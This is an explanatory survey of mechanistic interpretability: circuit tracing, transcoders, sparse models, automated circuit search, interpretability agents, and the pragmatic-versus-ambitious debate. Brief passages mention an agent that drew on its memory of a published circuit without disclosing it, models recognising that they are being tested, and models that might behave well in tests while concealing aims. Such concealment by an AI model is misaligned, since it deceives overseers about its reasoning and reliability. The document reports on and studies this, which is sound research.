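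The method can also reveal mechanisms that researchers did not expect. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude can plan a rhyme before it starts writing a line, though they had expected it to choose the rhyme only at the end. After a first line that ended in "grab it", Claude activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. Changing these features affected the final word of the second line only when the researchers changed them at the line break. In 25 other poems, inserting features for a chosen word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

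### How well the graphs match the model

*Circuit Tracing* reports several measures of accuracy. In the strictest test, the transcoder replaces all the MLP layers, without error terms. With 10 million features, this version of an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the figure. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for this model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, even with 30 million features.

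With the error terms restored, some of the influence on a graph's output comes from errors that nobody can interpret. In one representative graph, 61% of the influence began with the prompt's tokens and the rest with error terms. With separate transcoders in each layer, the tokens' share was 37%.

Interventions test whether the mechanisms also match. The influence of one feature on another in the graphs correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. One layer after a change, the real model and its replacement responded in similar directions (cosine similarity about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. Short paths through a graph are therefore more reliable than long ones.

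Accuracy also varies between prompts, and the graphs were informative for only about a quarter of them. For a malware request written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had triggered the model's refusal.

### Why the model attended to Sally

The largest omission is an explanation of attention patterns. The graphs include the information that heads move, but they don't show why heads attend to particular tokens. *Circuit Tracing* uses this text as an example: "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". An induction head would attend to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" raised the probability of "Sally", so it explains less than the 2021 analysis of a two-layer toy model did.

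The same problem affects multiple-choice questions. When Claude correctly chose option B for the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to the letter B but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention patterns through interactions between features. These explanations are often still complicated, because the work of attending can be spread over many heads.

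Graphs also leave out inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can matter. Claude has features for being unable to answer a question. These are active by default, but features for familiar names suppress them. A graph of a confident answer would not show the suppressed features unless someone thought to add them.

Finally, the features can be too specific. *Circuit Tracing* examined twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders tended to have even narrower features, so although increasing a transcoder's size reduces the error, it can make the general mechanism harder to see.

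### Newer models and open tools

Outside researchers cannot inspect the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, but in May 2025 Anthropic released a library for building attribution graphs on models with public weights. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that it first supported Gemma-2-2B and a small Llama model, and later Qwen3-4B. The library initially used a separate transcoder for each layer. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for training cross-layer transcoders at larger scale.

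Researchers have also applied attribution graphs to larger open models. Yavuz describes an experiment by Goodfire, an interpretability company, on Qwen3-32B. The model was given a riddle about *The Lion King* similar to the question in Yavuz's own tests, with the same correct answer, "Scar". Goodfire used an attribution graph to identify a group of 18 neurons. Removing them reduced the probability of "Scar" to 0.24, and the model gave the intermediate answer, "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers instead gave a probability of 0.91. The experiment shows that the group matters, but not that all 18 neurons are necessary. Yavuz found that removing four neurons was enough to produce the same change in the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

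### Were the neurons sparse enough already?

Goodfire's groups consist of ordinary neurons, not learned features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early, partly because they had measured them in the wrong place.

An MLP layer computes the activations of its neurons, then mixes them into an output vector for the residual stream. Earlier comparisons often used the coordinates of this output vector as "neurons". But a rotation could spread the same information over different coordinates, so there is little reason to expect any one coordinate to be meaningful. There is more reason to expect this of the individual activations before mixing, because the layer applies its nonlinear function to each of them separately.

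Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with sentence openings such as "The parents", after which the model should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked neurons on 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences, kept the highest-ranked, replaced the others with their averages, and measured the logit difference on 40 new pairs. Using the activations instead of the output coordinates made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Circuits of learned features from sparse autoencoders still needed somewhat fewer nodes.

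A better ranking method, RelP, closed the remaining gap. It estimates each neuron's importance from its activation and the gradient of the logit difference, after replacing the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations. Arora and colleagues used these approximations only to choose the neurons, then tested the circuits in the original model. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results.

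They then repeated the Dallas question on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their method selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into the six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude. Strengthening or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer as expected for every group except "state". For most of 50 similar questions, they could change the top answer from the capital to the state by adjusting a single neuron.

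This is good evidence that researchers can find useful circuits without training a transcoder, but it doesn't show that each neuron has one clear meaning. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and a neuron that promotes "Austin" has the description "words ending in 'un'". The circuits are also much less compact when measured by connections rather than neurons. For the verb task, a circuit needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

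The study also does not directly overturn the comparison in *Circuit Tracing*, where cross-layer transcoders did much better than neurons. Arora and colleagues object that *Circuit Tracing* selected neurons by how active they were, not by their estimated influence on the output. But their measurements compare neurons with sparse autoencoders, and their only comparison with cross-layer transcoders is a set of case studies. RelP also holds attention patterns fixed, so switching to neurons does not explain why a head attends where it does.

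### Models trained to have small circuits

Researchers can also train a model to be easier to interpret, instead of trying to interpret one that has already been trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. Each neuron could therefore read from and write to only a few places, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

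For each of 20 simple tasks, researchers searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything else was replaced with its average. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that was equally good at predicting code.

One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

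1. The first MLP layer produces two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A head in layer 10 uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

Unlike an attribution graph, this account explains both where the head attends and what it copies. Removing the circuit from an otherwise intact model also severely damages performance.

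In a second circuit, which closes nested lists, one head estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal from every opening bracket over the whole text. This led to the prediction that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The ordinary models may therefore use a related method, although a shared mistake is only indirect evidence.

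Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the best models. They have struggled to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They chose the three circuits they explained by hand partly because these looked simple, and each still took about a day. In more complex tasks, concepts remain spread over several nodes.

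Researchers studied an ordinary model by training a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and transferred the change to an ordinary four-layer model, the probability of a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These are early results on tiny models, but they offer a way to use an interpretable network to study one that nobody designed to be interpretable.

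*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and looks for the meaning of single weights. In the sparse models, a substantial share of the nonzero weights had an interpretation that passed the paper's tests, a much larger share than in ordinary models. Sparse models are therefore convenient for developing methods to interpret weights, but for now those methods work much less well on the models most people use.

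## Can circuit search be automated and run on very large models?

Researchers needed about a day to explain each small circuit by hand, even in the sparse models that OpenAI trained to be easy to interpret. Ordinary models are harder because GPT-2 small alone has about 32,000 connections among its heads, MLP layers, input and output, and researchers have to redo the patching experiments for each new task. The number of connections also grows roughly with the square of the number of components, because every component can feed every later one. Belinkov (2025) observed in *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability* that current methods still focus on simple tasks and small models, and called for automation and better algorithms.

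### Removing one connection at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the most repetitive part of the work. People still choose the task, the prompts and the units, and still interpret the result. In between, an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) runs the patching experiments:

1. Start at the output and pick one connection that feeds it.
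2. Replace what that connection carries with its value on a corrupted prompt, where the behaviour is absent.
3. If the model's predictions hardly change, remove the connection for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Do the same for every other connection into that component, then move back to the components that still feed the circuit.

"Hardly change" has an exact meaning. With G for the full model and H for what remains of it, ACDC removes a connection if

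D(G, H without the connection) − D(G, H) < τ

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and τ is a threshold the researcher sets. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. Researchers had already found the circuit for this task by hand. ACDC kept 68 connections, all of them in that circuit, and recovered all five types of component.

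ACDC was less reliable elsewhere. When it optimised the logit difference on the indirect-object task, it missed the negative name movers, because removing a head that lowers the right answer's score counts as an improvement. With KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds. Results also depended heavily on which corrupted prompts were used, and in one case on the order in which it tested the connections.

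Circuit search takes a lot of compute mainly because each test needs its own run of the model (a forward pass). *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) counted between 3,401 and 19,940 forward passes for ten behaviours in GPT-2 small.

### Estimating every patch at once

Attribution patching avoids most of those runs by estimating what each patch would do. Training a network already requires gradients, which describe how much the output would change if some internal value changed slightly. For a connection that carries activation e,

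estimated effect = (e on the corrupted prompt − e on the normal prompt) · (gradient of the metric with respect to e)

Suppose e is a single number that rises from 2 to 5, and the metric rises by 0.4 for each unit of e. The estimated effect is then 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. One forward pass on each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradients for all connections at once. The method therefore needs three passes per pair of prompts, however many connections the model has.

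Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, ranked connections by the size of this estimate and kept the top ones. On two of three tasks, their ranking matched the hand-made circuits better than ACDC did. ACDC tests each connection at most once, so the paper overstates the compute it needs when it describes it as growing exponentially with the number of components.

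The estimates themselves were poor. In a small model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects and were typically about twice the true size. They rely on the slope at the normal activation, but in the worst cases the curve flattened as the activation moved towards its corrupted value. Estimates with such errors can still be used to rank connections if the important ones come near the top. Both papers acknowledge that the hand-made circuits are also an imperfect standard for judging the results. Syed and colleagues recommend using attribution patching to discard most connections and then running ACDC on the rest.

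Attribution patching needs a metric other than KL divergence, such as the logit difference. KL divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing has been patched, so its gradient there is zero and every connection would get an estimate of zero. A common refinement, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, typically five. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which accounts for how the gradient changes.

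### Tests on known circuits and on a benchmark

A better test of a search method uses a model whose circuit is known for certain. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained such a model for the indirect-object task and included it in *MIB*, their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The benchmark also covers arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions, in four pretrained models of up to 8 billion parameters.

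In the pretrained models, where nobody knows the true circuit, the benchmark measures faithfulness:

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here m is a logit difference, and "nothing" is the model with every component patched. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model. Because a method could do well at one circuit size and badly at another, Mueller and colleagues calculate f at sizes from 0.1% of the connections upwards and average its distance from 1. These are some of the results:

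| Method | Known circuit: ranking score (1 is best, 0.5 is chance) | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small: distance (0 is best) | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 0.5B: distance | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients, varying the input | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
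| Integrated gradients, varying activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

Oddly, exact patching did worse than its own approximation, and worse than chance on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because they had to use fewer examples, since exact patching is so slow. That seems more likely than their other suggestion, that patching connections separately may not predict what happens when many change together, because attribution patching has the same weakness.

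In late 2025, a shared task invited other teams to improve on these results. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report gains from averaging several methods' scores and from discarding connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. The best method depended on the metric. One metric rewards circuits that favour the right answer as strongly as possible. By this measure, the top entry on GPT-2 small's indirect-object task scored 2.43, meaning its circuits preferred the right name far more strongly than the full model does. Such circuits are useful for finding components that promote the right answer, but they misrepresent a model that also contains components that suppress it.

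These results show that automated search works on models with billions of parameters, but the circuit it finds may not be the only one, since very different circuits in GPT-2 small can be equally accurate.

### Multiple-choice answers in a 70-billion-parameter model

The main attempt to analyse a much larger model by hand came earlier, in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), which studied Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. The researchers gave it multiple-choice questions on six topics it handled well. They studied how it finds the letter that goes with the answer, not how it determines the answer itself. A version with 7 billion parameters could not match answers to letters. On the full set of topics, it chose the right letter 26% of the time, about as often as guessing would, while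 the large model scored 68%.

The existing tools worked at this size. Because the residual stream is a sum, Lieberum and colleagues could calculate every component's direct effect on the logits without a separate run for each. They found that 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers) accounted for 80% of the total positive effect on the correct letter. Copying the activations of all 45 from a run on one question into a run on another recovered most of the performance on the first question.

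The most interesting of them were "correct letter" heads. Earlier heads carry information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt. The correct letter heads then attend from the end of the prompt to the matching label and copy its letter. Some other heads attended mostly to one particular letter, whatever the answer. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller effects when patched, and Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation for this.

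They then investigated what information the correct-letter heads use. Three dimensions of each head's queries and keys were enough to preserve its effect on ordinary questions. In one head, the keys for A, B, C and D formed four clusters, like the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query pointed towards the cluster for the right answer. Perhaps these dimensions encoded "first item in the list", "second item" and so on. If so, the heads should work with any labels.

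Changing the punctuation between options or removing the introduction made little difference, but the three dimensions worked only partly with other labels. With random capital letters, they recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. Lieberum and colleagues concluded that the heads combine a general code for list position with something specific to A, B, C and D. They had written a short program describing the heads, but its variable names, such as "item number", were only approximately right.

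Locating the last stage of the circuit in a very large model was fairly easy, but working out what it computed was much harder. Most of the earlier stages remained unexplored. The work was also slow, and the researchers called for more automation.

Mueller and colleagues later used DAS to revisit the question of position and letter in much smaller models. Suppose the right answer to one question is D, the fourth of four options. In a second question, the options are labelled Q, X, M and T, and the right answer is X, the second. Copying the answer's position from the second question into the first should produce B, while copying its letter should produce X. Arad and colleagues list results for simple questions about colours, in which swapping the position produced the predicted answer 77 to 78% of the time on average across layers, and 91 to 100% in the best layer.

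This is clearer evidence for a separate code for position than the Chinchilla study provided. But the prompts stated the answers, and the models were different, so it does not show what Chinchilla's heads represent. Non-linear maps raised some scores further, but Arad and colleagues warn that such a map may itself compute the variable.

### Learning how to search

ACDC and attribution patching search from scratch for each new task. Khadka instead trained a single search policy by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good sequences of choices. At each step, the policy can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 connections, cut all the outgoing connections of one component, or stop. It receives a reward for making the circuit smaller and a large penalty if faithfulness falls below a target.

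Khadka trained the policy on twelve behaviours in GPT-2 small, made up of four versions each of three tasks. Khadka then froze the policy and applied it to seven other behaviours, such as choosing "he" or "she" and completing acronyms. Despite the limited variety in training, the circuits the frozen policy found for the new behaviours had faithfulness scores of at least 0.83 and included most or all of the components that people had previously identified. Training the policy for eighty more rounds on each new behaviour improved the circuits.

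The table shows the number of connections each method needed to reach a faithfulness of about 0.9, with forward passes in brackets. The attribution method chooses connections from scores it has already calculated, so it needs no extra passes to select them.

| Behaviour | ACDC | Integrated gradients | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 211 (11,918) | 1,000 | 1,123 (2,528) |
| Numbers greater than a given one | 84 (4,383) | 100 | 464 (2,529) |
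| Gendered pronouns | 67 (4,155) | 100 | 390 (2,422) |
| Simple syllogism | 108 (7,682) | 3,000, just short of the target | 290 (2,446) |

The policy's figures leave out about 600,000 passes of initial training and about 40,000 passes of extra training for each new behaviour, including those in the last two rows. Without the extra training, the policy would save roughly 6,000 passes per behaviour compared with ACDC, so it would take about a hundred behaviours to make up for the initial training. The circuits would also usually be larger. Khadka claims only that a search procedure can be learned and reused, not that it saves passes overall.

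The policy also depends on attribution patching with integrated gradients, which first reduces the 32,000 connections to 3,000 candidates. Khadka had to leave out induction because a faithful circuit for it in GPT-2 small needed about 16,000 candidates. This is surprising because induction was the first mechanism that researchers understood in toy models. A larger model would make this problem worse, and Khadka has tested the policy only on GPT-2 small.

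### Agents that may already know the answer

Once a search has found a circuit, somebody has to work out what its parts do. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) gave this job to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model. The agent received the components of six published circuits, proposed explanations, and tested them by patching and examining attention. It used its tools about 14 times per component. GPT-5 then compared the agent's explanations with those of the original researchers.

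The agent did fairly well, though it rarely matched the published accounts completely. A simpler system, which had to explain a fixed set of experimental results in one attempt, did about as well. Greater freedom to design experiments therefore brought no consistent benefit, at least with this model and this scoring. Scores depended only on reaching the published conclusion, not on whether the experiments were sound.

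That conclusion was sometimes doubtful. One published circuit in Pythia-160M includes a "previous-token" head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show that behaviour. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them, so a system that reported this accurately could lose marks.

A more serious problem with the indirect-object task was that Claude knew enough about the published circuit that a correct explanation could have come from memory. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the circuit, without any experiments, it listed the classes of heads with their layer and head numbers. It made some mistakes, such as counting heads 1.4 and 2.2 as duplicate-token heads, which they are not in the published circuit. During the analysis, Claude never mentioned recognising the task and mostly avoided the original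 paper's terms, so nobody would have noticed that it knew the circuit without asking.

To test how much the system relied on memory, they mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Accuracy changed little until more than 70% of the results were scrambled, then fell substantially. If Claude had only been reciting from memory, the scrambling should not have affected accuracy. Accuracy may have held up under moderate scrambling because Claude relied partly on memory, or because real patterns were still visible in the data.

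Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't require a published answer for comparison. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly affect the model. They separately swapped the weights that determine where a head attends and those that determine what it copies. They then scored how much more interchangeable heads were within groups than between them, on a scale from −1 to 1. For the indirect-object circuit, the original researchers' groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03, and random groups averaged −0.28. The test checks the grouping but not the description of what each group does, so an agent could pass it with a wrong explanation.

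### Pragmatic and ambitious aims

Faster search matters less if complete explanations are the wrong goal. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned away from ambitious reverse engineering. Nanda (2025) explained the change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He had co-authored the Chinchilla study and had once called for at least twenty well-understood circuits in language models.

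The team argues for the change on the grounds that researchers need a way to tell whether their work is helping. It wants to choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for those problems in today's models. It recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing complex ones only when those fail. Nanda cites Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model recognises that it is being tested. In that work, steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activations, was more effective than complicated methods.

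Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers who built the sparse models, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is going on, and that circuits are becoming simpler and more faithful. An explanation might reveal a problem that nobody expected, whereas a proxy task can test only for problems that someone has already specified. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that looking inside a model takes more effort than testing it from outside. If researchers judge both approaches by the same scores, they will keep whatever scores well, even if it doesn't produce understanding.

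Readers have raised good objections to both positions. One reader of the pragmatic post replied that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. That is true, but the reply leaves out all the curiosity-driven research that led nowhere. A reader of Gao's post doubted that any person could fully understand an AI system, because it absorbs so much detail about the world. A more modest aim would be to answer any particular question about the system, given enough time. Even that may be hard to meet, since the Chinchilla study addressed a narrow question and its answer was only partly right.

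The two sides are closer in practice than their titles suggest. The DeepMind team still recommends some curiosity-driven work, as long as researchers limit the time they spend on it and check the results on a proxy task. The remaining disagreement is whether a partial explanation is worth having before anyone can show a use for it.

In their review, Barez and colleagues list pragmatic, ambitious and automated interpretability among six research orientations, each with its own assumptions and trade-offs. They describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. They consider it unclear whether current methods are adequate for the failures that matter most, such as a model that behaves well in tests while concealing other aims.
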